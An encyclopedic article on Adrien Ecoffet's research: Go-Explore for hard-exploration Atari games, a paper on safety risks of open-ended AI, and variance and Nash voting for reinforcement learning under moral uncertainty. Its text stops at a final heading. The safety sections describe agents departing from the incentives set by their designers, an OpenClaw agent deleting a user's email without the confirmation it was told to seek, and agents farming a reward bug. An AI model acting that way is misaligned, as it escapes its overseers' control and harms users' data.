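# Adrien Ecoffet: moral uncertainty in reinforcement learning and work on superalignment

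## Career and early work on exploration and open-ended search, 2018 to 2021

Adrien Ecoffet is a research scientist at OpenAI who works on AI safety and reinforcement learning (RL), the training of agents by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. At Uber AI Labs, Ecoffet led the development of Go-Explore, an algorithm that set records in 2018 on two Atari games where earlier learning methods had made little progress. Ecoffet's later papers, nearly all co-authored, are about how a machine should act when it is unclear which ethical theory is right, and how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

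Ecoffet studied computer engineering at EPITECH in France and received a master's degree in computer science from Georgia Tech in 2018. According to The Org's career profile, *Adrien Ecoffet*, Ecoffet built search products and core parts of the advertising system at the question-and-answer site Quora before moving into research. Ecoffet was a research scientist at Uber AI Labs by November 2018 and later moved to OpenAI. ML Anthology's list of conference papers, *Ecoffet, Adrien*, includes "Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty" (2021), written with Joel Lehman, followed by OpenAI papers on learning from video and on training strong models with weak supervision.

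### How an agent learns from reward

At each step an RL agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, which may be zero. In an Atari game the state is roughly what the screen shows, the actions are joystick moves, and the reward is the change in score. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

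Many algorithms do this by estimating Q-values. A Q-value is the total future reward that the agent can expect after taking a given action in a given state. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois define it, for an agent that acts as well as possible afterwards, by a rule that refers back to itself:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ is the action and $s'$ is the next state. The Q-value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted Q-value of the best next action. An agent with accurate Q-values only has to pick the action with the highest Q-value.

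The estimates are useless at the start of training, so the agent needs another way to gather experience. Lawrence University's *Learning to play Atari games* describes the common solution, in which the agent acts almost entirely at random at first and then relies more and more on the estimates. Once a random action earns points, the rule above carries that value back to the states that led there. If random play never earns any points, there is no value to carry back, and the agent has no basis for preferring one action to another.

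### Why sparse rewards defeat ordinary exploration

Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall are two 1980s games in which random play almost never earns points. MIT Technology Review reported that standard RL agents seldom get past the opening room of Montezuma's Revenge. Pitfall is harder still. Ecoffet, Lehman, Clune and Stanley wrote in their 2018 announcement, *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, that its 255 rooms hold only 32 positive rewards and that many actions lose a few points, so most algorithms learn to stand still. Researchers call rewards sparse when they are rare, as in Montezuma's Revenge, and deceptive when they lead a learner away from the better long-term result, as in Pitfall.

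The dominant remedy at the time was intrinsic motivation, in which "the agent is simply rewarded for discovering new areas," as Ecoffet, Joost Huizinga and Jeff Clune wrote in a piece published by NVIDIA. The best such method averaged 11,347 points on Montezuma's Revenge and scored nothing on Pitfall.

In *First return, then explore*, published in *Nature* in 2021, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) traced the failure to two problems, the first of which they called detachment. Suppose an agent stands between two mazes and explores half of the western one, collecting bonuses on the way. By chance it then wanders into the eastern maze and explores all of it. Half of the western maze remains unexplored, but the agent has already collected the bonuses on the path to it, so it has no incentive to return, and its neural network may have lost the skill of getting there.

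The other problem, derailment, occurs when an agent explores on its way to a place that is hard to reach. RL agents typically explore by mixing random actions into everything they do. For example, if a ledge takes 100 exact actions to reach and random exploration spoils 5 percent of actions, the agent gets back to the ledge in only about 0.6 percent of attempts ($0.95^{100}$) and almost never finds out what lies beyond it.

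### How Go-Explore works

*Go-Explore* (2019), the first full paper on the algorithm, proposed to store the places that an agent has visited and to go back to one before exploring further. The store is called the archive, and each entry keeps the route that led to it. The exploration phase repeats one loop:

1. Choose an entry from the archive at random, with a preference for promising ones.
2. Return to that place without exploring on the way.
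3. Explore from there. In the Atari experiments this meant 100 random actions, with a 95 percent chance of repeating the previous action so that the agent kept moving in one direction.
4. Add every new place to the archive. If the agent reached a known place by a better route (a higher score, or fewer steps), replace the old route.

The archive deals with detachment, because the half-explored maze stays on the list. Returning first deals with derailment.

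An Atari game has too many distinct screens to store each one, so the algorithm groups similar screens into cells and keeps one entry per cell. The 2018 version shrank each picture to 11 by 8 gray pixels with eight levels of brightness, and treated screens that looked the same at that size as one cell. The coarseness matters a good deal. With one cell for every frame the archive becomes unmanageable, and with a single cell for all frames nothing ever counts as new. The *Nature* version therefore tunes the coarseness as it goes, by maximizing this quantity over a sample of recent frames:

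$$\frac{H}{L},\qquad\text{where}\quad H=\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\log\frac{1}{p_i}\quad\text{and}\quad L=\sqrt{1+\frac{|n-T|}{T}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of cells a candidate setting produces, $T$ is the target number, and $p_i$ is the share of frames in cell $i$. $H$ reaches 1 when the frames are spread evenly over the cells. $L$ equals 1 when $n$ equals $T$, and grows as $n$ moves away from $T$. The best setting thus sorts the frames evenly into about $T$ cells, and finding it requires no knowledge of the particular game.

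The researchers also ran a version that uses knowledge of the game. Its cells record the agent's room and position. For Montezuma's Revenge, they also record the level and the keys the agent holds. Small hand-written programs read this information from the screen.

The fastest way to return to a cell is to reload a saved state of the emulator, the program that imitates the Atari console. This solved the first level of Montezuma's Revenge 45 times faster than replaying the stored actions. But a route found this way is a fixed list of joystick moves, and it fails as soon as the game's timing shifts. A second phase, which the researchers call robustification, turns such routes into a policy that can handle variation. It uses the "backward algorithm" of Tim Salimans and Richard Chen, which starts the agent near the end of a recorded route, lets it learn to finish from there, and gradually moves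 the starting point back toward the beginning. Ecoffet and the other researchers added randomness to the game during this phase and supplied routes from ten separate runs. The trained policy often outscored the routes it learned from. On Montezuma's Revenge, the average score rose from 24,758 to 43,791.

### Scores on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall

The table gives the average scores that Ecoffet and colleagues report. They tested the agents with "sticky actions," where the game sometimes randomly repeats the agent's last action instead of using the new one.

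| | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier algorithm | 11,618 | 0 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Go-Explore, cells from shrunken images | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore, cells with game knowledge | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Policy-based Go-Explore, cells with game knowledge | 97,728 | 20,093 |

Go-Explore scored far higher than earlier algorithms, but how far its scores were "superhuman" depends on which humans they are compared with. The 2018 announcement listed human experts at 34,900 points on Montezuma's Revenge, seven times the human average in the table, and the world record was about 1.2 million. Without game knowledge, Go-Explore beat the experts by a moderate margin, and it beat the average Pitfall player by only 8 percent. It needed game knowledge to beat the Montezuma's Revenge world record.

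Points are also an imperfect measure of exploration. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a bug in Montezuma's Revenge in which an agent carrying a key can lose it and collect a reward by touching a certain platform. Because the key in the first room reappears after a while, the agent can repeat this forever without seeing anything new. Rooms and levels are harder to inflate, and the result holds up on those measures. With game knowledge, the exploration phase found all 255 rooms of Pitfall and reached the end of level 3 of Montezuma's Revenge, after which the levels barely change.

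The same method beat the average human on all eleven Atari games that the researchers chose as especially hard, and matched or beat the best earlier algorithm on each. Its exploration phase found routes with superhuman scores in all 55 games they tried, but this is a weaker result because they trained robust policies from the routes only for the eleven hard games.

They also tested Go-Explore on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. The arm earned a reward only for putting the object on the right shelf. PPO, a standard RL algorithm, found no reward in a billion frames of training. Neither did an agent with intrinsic motivation that used the same cells as Go-Explore and had 50 times as much experience as Go-Explore's exploration phase. Go-Explore's policies succeeded in 99 percent of trials. The intrinsic-motivation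 agent never learned to grasp reliably, which the researchers attributed to derailment. The comparison supports their explanation, although Go-Explore also had the advantage of being able to reload the simulator.

### The objection to restoring simulator states

Soon after Go-Explore was announced in November 2018, readers complained that it had found its solutions in a fully predictable version of the games, and that the tests had left out sticky actions, which randomly repeat the player's previous action. The method also relied on jumping directly back to earlier game states, which a robot in the real world cannot do.

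The announcement had reported an average of 469,209 points on Montezuma's Revenge with game knowledge, and that score did depend on testing without sticky actions. The same networks scored far lower once the game had sticky actions, though they still beat earlier methods. After the researchers repeated the robustification phase with sticky actions included, the average was 281,264, which was still a record.

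The objection about training is more serious. Lehman and colleagues replied that most RL already happens in simulators, which programmers can make predictable and resettable. They saw no reason to give up that advantage if only the finished policy has to handle randomness. They accepted that some agents have to learn directly in the real world, and proposed separate benchmarks for the two cases. They conceded that an earlier method still held the record on the stricter one.

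The *Nature* paper removed the reloading. In policy-based Go-Explore, the agent trains a policy during exploration that takes a target cell as input and tries to reach it. Distant targets are hard for such policies, so the agent follows the best known route one cell at a time. It also trains repeatedly on its own rare successes. This takes more computation than reloading, since the agent has to play its way back every time, but the agent can learn once how to pass an obstacle and reuse the skill, and it can detect early when a route worked only by luck. Exploring with the policy discovered over four times as many new cells as taking random actions.

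The policy-based scores, 97,728 and 20,093, are well above those of both the earlier algorithms and the average human, which rebuts the criticism that the results come from reloading alone. Reloading may still matter, since the version with reloading scored almost 18 times as much on Montezuma's Revenge, though the policy-based agent was still improving when training stopped. The researchers tested the policy-based version only with cells that contain game knowledge, so it remained unknown how well it would do with shrunken images.

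Researchers have since applied the idea to language models. In *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* (2025), Zheng, Xing and colleagues train models on mathematics by restarting their reasoning from the points where the next word was most uncertain. *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) describes variants of Go-Explore in which a language model picks the archived state to return to.

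### Open-ended search and its safety

Go-Explore's archive comes from a branch of evolutionary computation that collects many different good solutions instead of a single best one. The same tradition studies open-ended search, which is meant to keep producing new and varied results without a fixed goal. One early example is Tierra, a digital world of self-copying programs. Its designer started it with one such program, and evolution produced parasites, then parasites of those parasites.

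In 2020 Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman examined what could go wrong with open-ended AI systems in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*. They described the most ambitious use of open-ended search as an algorithm that carries out its own program of AI research, and presented this as a distant aim that most researchers would find quixotic. By late 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of the research, although mostly on tasks that people set for them.

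The paper distinguishes three levels at which a search can depart from what its designer wanted. The ideal objective is what the designer has in mind, including unstated requirements such as that nobody gets hurt. The explicit incentives are what the algorithm selects for. In ordinary machine learning these two are close. For example, someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the explicit incentives match the ideal objective much less closely, because the designer can only guess which pressures will eventually lead to something useful. Agent incentives are what the agents produced by the search pursue.

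For the sake of argument, the paper treats biological evolution as a search for beneficial general intelligence. Viewed this way, evolution shows all three levels at once. Its explicit incentive was survival and reproduction, not intelligence, yet it produced humans. Humans in turn pursue stand-ins for reproductive success, such as food and sex. Hunger served people well when food was scarce, but in rich countries more people now die of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation. Birth control lets people satisfy sexual desire without reproducing.

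Much AI safety research treats this kind of gap as the danger itself. A very capable system that pursues a slightly wrong goal may cause a disaster, so the designer should tie its incentives as closely as possible to human interests. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that in humans the gap also did a great deal of good. People can reflect on their inherited desires and pursue justice, art or friendship even when this makes them reproduce less. On this view, nearly everything of moral worth depends on that freedom. A designer of open-ended search might therefore want agents that can move beyond the incentives that produced them.

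The example of evolution is less reassuring than it first appears, because people who approve of its outcome are judging by values that evolution helped to shape. A designer would see the same outcome as a loss of control, because the search selected for reproduction but produced creatures that use contraception. Ecoffet and his co-authors do not suggest that an AI system freed from its original incentives would be benevolent. They accept that a highly intelligent agent could pursue a worthless goal, and they leave open whether evolution would produce moral agents if it ran again.

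They argue more broadly that creativity and control are in tension. They imagine two societies that both want to develop a certain technology. One lets scientists study anything and publish everything, and will probably also discover new weapons. The other has a central agency that assigns research topics and restricts what scientists may share, and may never develop the technology. Evidence from biology is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in about 30 generations, which suggests that people can steer the products of an open-ended process afterwards. But an attempt to breed bees for more honey led to "killer bees," and the cane toads that Australia imported to control a pest did great damage and failed to control it.

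Two of the experiments the paper proposes would measure this tension. In one, called selective discovery, a search algorithm is given a list of wanted kinds of solution and a list of forbidden kinds. It has to find good examples of the wanted kinds without ever producing a good example of a forbidden one. In a simpler version, a simulated robot has to discover as many new behaviors as possible without ever crashing. This is difficult because a search normally learns that a region is bad by visiting it, so the algorithm would have to infer danger from nearby regions.

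The other experiment concerns the reality gap, the difference between a simulation and the world where an agent will eventually act. Testing this with real robots is slow, especially when the search generates its own obstacle courses and someone has to build each one. The authors suggest using two simulations instead, training agents in the cruder one and treating the more accurate one as reality. A first version could change some physical constants in POET, an existing system that evolves obstacle courses along with the agents that cross them. This would make experiments easier to run. However, as the authors acknowledge, a second simulation does not fully represent the real world, so an agent that copes with altered gravity may still fail on something that neither simulation contains.

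The paper makes "few confident recommendations," explaining that the problem is complex and hardly anyone had studied it. It reports no new experiments.

### Later reception

Some researchers cite the paper as a caution while working to build such systems. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) cite it in the opening sentence of *OMNI*, where they say that the benefits of more powerful AI depend on solving the problems of AI safety. They then use language models to select tasks that an open-ended learner should find interesting.

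Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that they first posted in 2025, take up the tension between creativity and control directly. They give two reasons for it. An open-ended system has no fixed goal by which to steer it, and both the system and its surroundings keep changing, so that guidance which worked last month may no longer apply. They also put the problem into mathematical form. Suppose an observer studies a system's products up to time $t$ and then stops learning. The system counts as novel if, for any later time $u$, there is a still later time $v$ whose product this observer predicts less well:

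$$\text{for every } u>t \text{ there is a } v>u \text{ such that } e_t(v)>e_t(u)$$

Here $e_t(u)$ is the observer's expected error in predicting the product of time $u$ from only what appeared up to time $t$. A safety test at time $t$ therefore cannot guarantee that everything produced later will be safe. However, a program that paints ever stranger pictures could satisfy the definition without hurting anyone. Sheth and colleagues allow for this by accepting weaker guarantees in art and games than in robotics or medicine.

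They go beyond the 2020 paper in claiming that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle," in which a gain on any two must come at the expense of the third. Their evidence is the rapid growth of OpenClaw, a software agent whose users share add-on skills. Its registry passed 5,400 skills within 60 days of launch, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities there. This fits the claim, but careless engineering would produce the same result, and a single case cannot show that the trade-off is unavoidable. In another example, more relevant to control, an OpenClaw agent began to delete a user's email after the software that condensed its working memory dropped an instruction to ask first. The agent was not fully open-ended, and they present the example only as an early sign of the problem.

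The proposals by Ecoffet and his coauthors come close to the selective-discovery test. A designer could confine the search to behaviors close to those already known to be safe. In simple domains, exact rules could set the limits. Where nobody can write such rules, they suggest that a language model might judge how new and how risky each product is.

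## How an agent can act on several ethical theories at once

A designer who writes an agent's reward has to decide which morality it should express, and philosophers disagree about that. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), Ecoffet and Lehman proposed training agents without settling the question first. Their agents weigh several ethical theories at once, and each theory's influence depends on how confident the designer is in it. They presented the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2021.

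Nearly all the examples in the paper use two theories, utilitarianism and deontology. Utilitarianism judges an action only by its consequences for everyone's well-being. In the paper's simple version, the right action is the one that harms the fewest people. Deontology judges actions by duties and prohibitions, and many versions treat causing harm as worse than allowing it.

Utilitarianism and deontology conflict in the trolley problem, which goes back to the philosopher Philippa Foot. A runaway trolley is heading for several people. Someone next to a switch can divert it to another track, where it will hit one person instead. Utilitarianism favors switching whenever there is more than one person on the main track. Deontology, as the paper models it, favors doing nothing, because switching would actively harm someone.

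### Moral uncertainty in philosophy

When a person is unsure which of two ethical theories is right, following the more plausible one may be reckless. *Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill's 2014 doctoral thesis at Oxford, illustrates this with a doctor who has enough of a drug to cure either one human or two chimpanzees, and is unsure whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. If the doctor splits the drug, the human recovers almost completely and the chimpanzees recover partially. MacAskill values this outcome at 99 out of a possible 100 if chimpanzees do not matter, and 199 out of a possible 200 if they matter as much as humans. Splitting the drug is not the best option on either view, but it avoids the risk of a serious wrong.

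A credence is the degree of belief in a theory, from 0 to 1, and the credences of all the theories sum to 1. Choice-worthiness is the score a theory gives an option. MacAskill argues that if the scores of different theories are comparable, people should choose the option with the highest expected choice-worthiness, which is the average of its scores weighted by credence.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, these questions have received sustained attention since Ted Lockhart's book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000). Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, reject the whole approach because they hold that what people ought to do depends on the true moral principles and not on their beliefs about them. The usual reply is that the true principles are hard to discover, and people still have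 to decide what to do. Someone who programs a machine is in the same position, and has to choose a rule before the machine acts.

### From single choices to sequences

Philosophers have mostly studied moral uncertainty one decision at a time. An RL agent makes many decisions in a row, and the early ones affect which options it has later. In one of the paper's trolley problems, the agent can stop the trolley by pushing a large man onto the tracks, but it first has to lie to a guard who protects him. The lie helps only if the agent then pushes the man, and the theory that favors the lie may not have enough influence to make the agent do so.

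Ecoffet and Lehman therefore put moral uncertainty into the standard framework of RL, but with one scoring function per theory instead of a single reward. The choice-worthiness function $W_i(s,a,s')$ is the score that theory $i$ gives to taking action $a$ in state $s$ and ending up in state $s'$. The credence in theory $i$ is $C_i$. Each theory also has its own Q-values, the total choice-worthiness it can expect after an action:

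$$Q_i(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma_i^{\,t}\,W_i(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\;\middle|\;s_0=s,\;a_0=a\right]$$

The policy $\pi$ is the same for all theories, since there is only one agent. $Q_i$ therefore measures how well things will go by the standards of theory $i$ if the agent takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$, the compromise between all the theories. The discount factor $\gamma_i$ can differ between theories, because later outcomes may matter more under some theories than others.

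The framework assumes that every theory can supply meaningful numbers, which is doubtful for some theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kantian ethics includes no claim that murder is ten times as wrong as lying. For theories that only rank options, MacAskill suggests the Borda count, a voting method that turns an option's place in the ranking into a score. Ecoffet and Lehman mention this method but work only with theories that already have numerical scores.

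### Expected choice-worthiness and the problem of scale

The obvious way to combine the theories is to add up their scores, weighted by credence, and use the result as an ordinary reward:

$$R(s,a,s')=\sum_i C_i\,W_i(s,a,s')$$

Any standard RL algorithm can then maximize expected choice-worthiness. The trouble is that the answer depends on the units. In the classic trolley problem, with $X$ people on the main track, the paper uses these scores:

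| | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 |

Let $C_U$ be the credence in utilitarianism. Switching has an expected choice-worthiness of −1, and doing nothing has $-C_U X$, so the agent switches if $C_U$ is greater than $1/X$. With four people on the track, a credence above 25 percent is enough.

Multiplying deontology's scores by 10 gives switching −10 and leaves doing nothing at 0. The theory is the same in different units, much as a distance is the same in centimeters and millimeters. But the agent now switches only if $C_U$ is greater than $10/(X+9)$, or about 77 percent with four people on the track. An agent with equal credence in both theories would switch with the original scores and do nothing with the new ones. The utilitarian scores count people harmed, while the deontological scores measure the extent to which the agent caused the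 harm. Neither theory determines how many units of one score equal a unit of the other.

Finding something on which two theories agree does not always give an exchange rate between them. MacAskill shows this with two closely related theories, utilitarianism and prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Both hold that saving two people in identical circumstances is twice as good as saving one. Suppose a drug gives someone nine more years of life, and prioritarianism values a life at the square root of its length. For a 16-year-old, the gain is 9 units on utilitarianism and 1 on prioritarianism ($\sqrt{25}-\sqrt{16}$). For a 64-year-old, it is still 9 on utilitarianism but only about half a unit on prioritarianism. The exchange rate nearly doubles if the drug goes to the 64-year-old instead of the 16-year-old.

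MacAskill thinks that some comparisons between theories are clearly meaningful, such as the statement that breaking a deathbed promise is much worse on standard non-consequentialist theories than on utilitarianism. Ecoffet and Lehman acknowledge that their methods rest on the assumption that some theories have no common scale. They suggest that if a common scale exists but is hard to find, researchers could try to infer it from people's judgments about what an agent should do.

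### Proportional say and Arrow's theorem

When theories share no common scale, the paper relies instead on a principle of fairness called proportional say, under which a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the size of the values it assigns to actions. The problem then resembles an election in which the theories are the voters and the actions are the candidates.

The simplest such election is a lottery. At each step, the agent picks a theory at random, with a probability equal to its credence, and does what that theory ranks highest. This has two serious flaws. First, the agent never compromises. If three actions score 0, 99 and 100 under one theory and 100, 99 and 0 under another, it will never choose the middle action, although that action is nearly ideal under both. Second, the agent eventually acts on even very improbable theories. If a theory with a credence of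 0.1 percent ranks shutting down the internet forever highest, the agent has a 63 percent chance of doing so within 1,000 steps.

Methods without chance run into a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. When there are at least three options, no method of combining rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. One of them is that no single voter always gets their way. The two that matter most here are:

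- **Pareto efficiency.** If one action is at least as good as another on every theory, and better on at least one, the agent should not choose the worse action.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** Adding an option that the agent would never choose should not change its choice among the others.

Ecoffet and Lehman conclude that there is probably no ideal algorithm, only a range of algorithms with different weaknesses. Of the two they propose, Nash voting can violate Pareto efficiency, and variance voting can violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

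### Nash voting

In Nash voting, each theory has its own voting agent, a neural network that learns by RL. At each step, every voting agent casts a positive or negative vote on each available action. All voting agents start with the same budget, which has to last for the whole episode, and each vote reduces it by the vote's absolute size. The system multiplies each vote by the theory's credence, adds up the results for each action, and takes the action with the highest total.

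Lehman and Ecoffet, in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, the slides for their conference talk, give this example of a single step:

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget before the vote | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Vote on doing nothing | 1 | −0.5 |
| Vote on switching | −2 | 1 |
| Cost | 3 | 1.5 |
| Credence | 20% | 80% |
| Weighted vote on doing nothing | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Weighted vote on switching | −0.4 | 0.8 |
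| Budget after the vote | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The totals are −0.2 for doing nothing and 0.4 for switching, so the agent switches. Theory 1 cast larger votes but lost because of its low credence, and it has little of its voting budget left for later decisions.

In Nash voting, each voting agent learns how to spend its budget by training against the others to maximize the total choice-worthiness of its own theory. It can learn to save votes for decisions where more is at stake. The method is named after the Nash equilibrium of game theory, a situation in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Such an equilibrium can be bad for everyone, so Nash voting does not guarantee Pareto efficiency. Strategic voting also has a drawback when there is only one decision to make. An agent then has no reason to save votes, so it spends its whole budget however little is at stake, and the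 theory with the higher credence wins.

Credence could instead determine the budgets, with more probable theories getting larger ones. Ecoffet and Lehman reject this because the result can depend on how finely someone divides up the theories. Suppose deontology has a credence of 40 percent and utilitarianism 60 percent in a single trolley decision. For this example, suppose also that only positive votes are possible and that a vote uses up its square from the budget, so a budget of 0.4 allows a vote of $\sqrt{0.4}$. Deontology then has a vote of about 0.63 and utilitarianism about 0.77, so the agent switches the trolley.

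Now suppose that deontology has two versions, which agree completely about this case. Each gets a credence of 20 percent and a vote of $\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 0.45. Together they have 0.89, which beats utilitarianism's 0.77, so the decision reverses and the agent does nothing, even though the distinction between the two versions has no bearing on the case. This reversal doesn't happen if every theory has the same budget and the system multiplies the votes by credence. Deontology then has 0.4 both before and after the split (0.2 + 0.2), against 0.6 for utilitarianism.

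The reversal in this example comes from the square root. If votes cost their absolute size, larger budgets would also have given 0.4 against 0.6 both times. But the general problem is familiar in philosophy. MacAskill uses a similar case, also with credences of 40 and 60 percent, to argue against following the most probable theory. If the 60 percent theory is split into two variants of 30 percent each, the 40 percent theory becomes the most probable. Since most ethical theories have countless variants, a method affected by such splitting would give arbitrary results.

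### Variance voting

Variance voting removes the strategy. Votes have to reflect how good each action really is according to the theory, and the only freedom left is the choice of scale. Ecoffet and Lehman derive the method from Nash voting in a few steps. First, they require every vote to be a shifted and rescaled Q-value:

$$V_i(s,a)=\frac{Q_i(s,a)-\beta_i(s)}{\alpha_i}$$

Votes cost their square, and the derivation assumes that the agent passes through a fixed sequence of $n$ states with $k$ actions in each. The total budget is $nk$. The shift $\beta_i(s)$ changes all votes in a state by the same amount, so it cannot affect which action wins. A voting agent should therefore pick the cheapest shift, which is the average Q-value in that state, $\mu_i(s)$. The scale $\alpha_i$ should be as small as the budget allows, because a smaller divisor makes the votes larger. The budget runs out exactly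 when $\alpha_i^2$ equals the mean variance of the Q-values:

$$\sigma_i^2=\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{a}\bigl(Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)\bigr)^2\right]$$

The inner sum measures how far apart the actions are in one state, according to theory $i$, and the expectation averages this over the states that the agent visits. The agent then chooses the action with the highest total vote, weighted by credence:

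$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\sum_i C_i\,V_i(s,a),\qquad\text{with}\qquad V_i(s,a)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon+\sigma_i^2}}\,\bigl(Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)\bigr)$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero when a theory is indifferent between all actions. Multiplying a theory's scores by 10 also multiplies the square root of its variance by 10, so apart from the tiny effect of $\varepsilon$, the scale of a theory's scores no longer affects its votes.

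MacAskill had already recommended variance voting on philosophical grounds, as an improvement on Lockhart's rule. That rule treats the best available option as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad. MacAskill objects that this gives too much power to theories that put almost every option at one extreme or the other. In an example from his thesis, one theory absolutely forbids lying, and the other is a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion people living in agony. If Lockhart's rule covers all possible decisions, it treats a single lie as equal to that outcome. Someone with only 1 percent credence in the first theory would then have to tell a murderer the truth or stay silent, even if lying would save their family.

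The case for using variance is good but not conclusive. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) define equal influence precisely in two ways. Variance is the only measure they can derive from reasonable assumptions under both definitions. But they endorse it only tentatively, and slightly different assumptions support at least one other measure under each definition.

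Variance voting satisfies Pareto efficiency. Suppose one action's Q-value is at least as high as another's on every theory, and higher on at least one theory with positive credence. For each theory, variance voting subtracts the same average from both Q-values and divides them by the same positive number, which preserves their order. The better action therefore has a higher total vote, so the agent cannot choose the worse one.

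This proof assumes that each theory has the same credence for every action. Szabo and Modgil (2026) question that assumption in *Accounting for Context*. They imagine a firefighting robot that can save either a patient or a supply of insulin in a country under blockade. The value of the insulin depends on how long the blockade lasts, which the robot cannot predict well, so they lower the credence in utilitarianism only for saving the insulin. They prove that a broad class of methods, including expected choice-worthiness, can then choose an action that every theory ranks below another. For example, suppose one theory scores two actions at 10 and 9, and another scores them at 2 and 1. If the first theory has a credence of 10 percent for the first action and 50 percent for the second, and the other theory has the rest, the weighted scores are 2.8 and 5, so the method chooses the worse action.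 Szabo and Modgil do not think this is necessarily a mistake. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined.

### Learning Q-values that the agent can act on

Ordinary Q-learning would give variance voting the wrong Q-values. It updates its estimate for an action toward this target:

$$W_i(s,a,s')+\gamma_i\max_{a'}Q_i(s',a')$$

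The maximum assumes that the next action will be the best one according to theory $i$, but with several theories it may not be. In the guard example with four people on the track and no discounting, utilitarianism assigns −4 to doing nothing, −1 to pushing the man, and 0 to the lie itself. Q-learning therefore values the lie at −1, as if the push were certain to follow. If deontology has enough credence to block the push, the trolley hits the four people and the true value of the lie is −4. The agent may lie to the guard and then do nothing, which is worse than only doing nothing according to deontology and no better according to utilitarianism. Researchers call this mistake the illusion of control.

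Ecoffet and Lehman avoid it with SARSA, an older RL algorithm whose name stands for state, action, reward, state, action. Its target uses the next action $a'$ that the shared policy actually takes:

$$W_i(s,a,s')+\gamma_i\,Q_i(s',a')$$

The utilitarian Q-value for lying then falls to −4 whenever the push will not follow the lie. The idea comes from *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003), which describes an agent made up of several learners with separate rewards. The agent chooses the action with the highest sum of Q-values. Russell and Zimdars showed that it behaves optimally if the learners use SARSA, but not if they use Q-learning.

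That guarantee does not directly apply to variance voting, because the agent's choices depend on the variances, which themselves depend on the states the agent visits. Ecoffet and Lehman constructed an example in which the policy switches between two actions forever, although the variances settled in their experiments.

They also made it possible for a designer who becomes more confident in one theory to change the credences without retraining the agent. The networks receive the credences as an input, and each training episode uses a new random set. A second network for each theory estimates that theory's variance from the credences.

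### The classic trolley problem worked through

A simplified calculation with two options and a single decision shows how variance voting trades off credence against stakes. The variance of each theory's scores is the square of half the difference between them. For deontology the difference is always 1, so the variance is 0.25. For utilitarianism the difference is $X-1$. In the paper's training runs, $X$ is equally likely to take any value from 1 to 10, including fractions, so utilitarianism's mean variance is 6.75.

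The square roots are 0.5 and about 2.6. Deontology's vote on switching is therefore −0.5/0.5, or −1, and utilitarianism's is $(X-1)/2$ divided by 2.6, or about $(X-1)/5.2$. The votes on doing nothing are the same with the opposite sign. The agent switches when

$$C_U\,\frac{X-1}{5.2}>1-C_U,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad C_U>\frac{5.2}{X+4.2}$$

The table compares the utilitarian credence that each method requires before the agent switches:

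| People on the main track | Expected choice-worthiness | The same, with deontology's scores × 10 | Variance voting, on either scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 91% | 84% |
| 4 | 25% | 77% | 63% |
| 10 | 10% | 53% | 37% |

With one person on each track, utilitarianism favors neither choice, so the agent does nothing if it gives deontology any credence. As more people are at risk, the agent needs less credence in utilitarianism to act.

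This sensitivity to the stakes arises only because the variance is averaged over many decisions. If the agent calculated it separately for each decision, utilitarianism's vote on switching would be 1 whether there were 2 or 10 people on the track, and the threshold would always be 50 percent. Partly for this reason, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to average over all the decisions someone might face. They admit that this is hard in practice, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that there may be no principled way to weight each possible option.

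Ecoffet and Lehman's average over the states that the agent visits is easy to compute, but it makes the result depend on the training environment. If $X$ ranged from 1 to 100 instead of 1 to 10, the mean variance for utilitarianism would be about 817. With ten people on the track, the agent would then need a utilitarian credence of 86 percent to switch, instead of 37 percent. The theories, the credences and the decision would be the same. With variance voting, designers do not have to choose a unit for each theory, but they still influence the balance between theories when they choose the training situations.

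## What the moral uncertainty experiments showed, and the case for ethical machines

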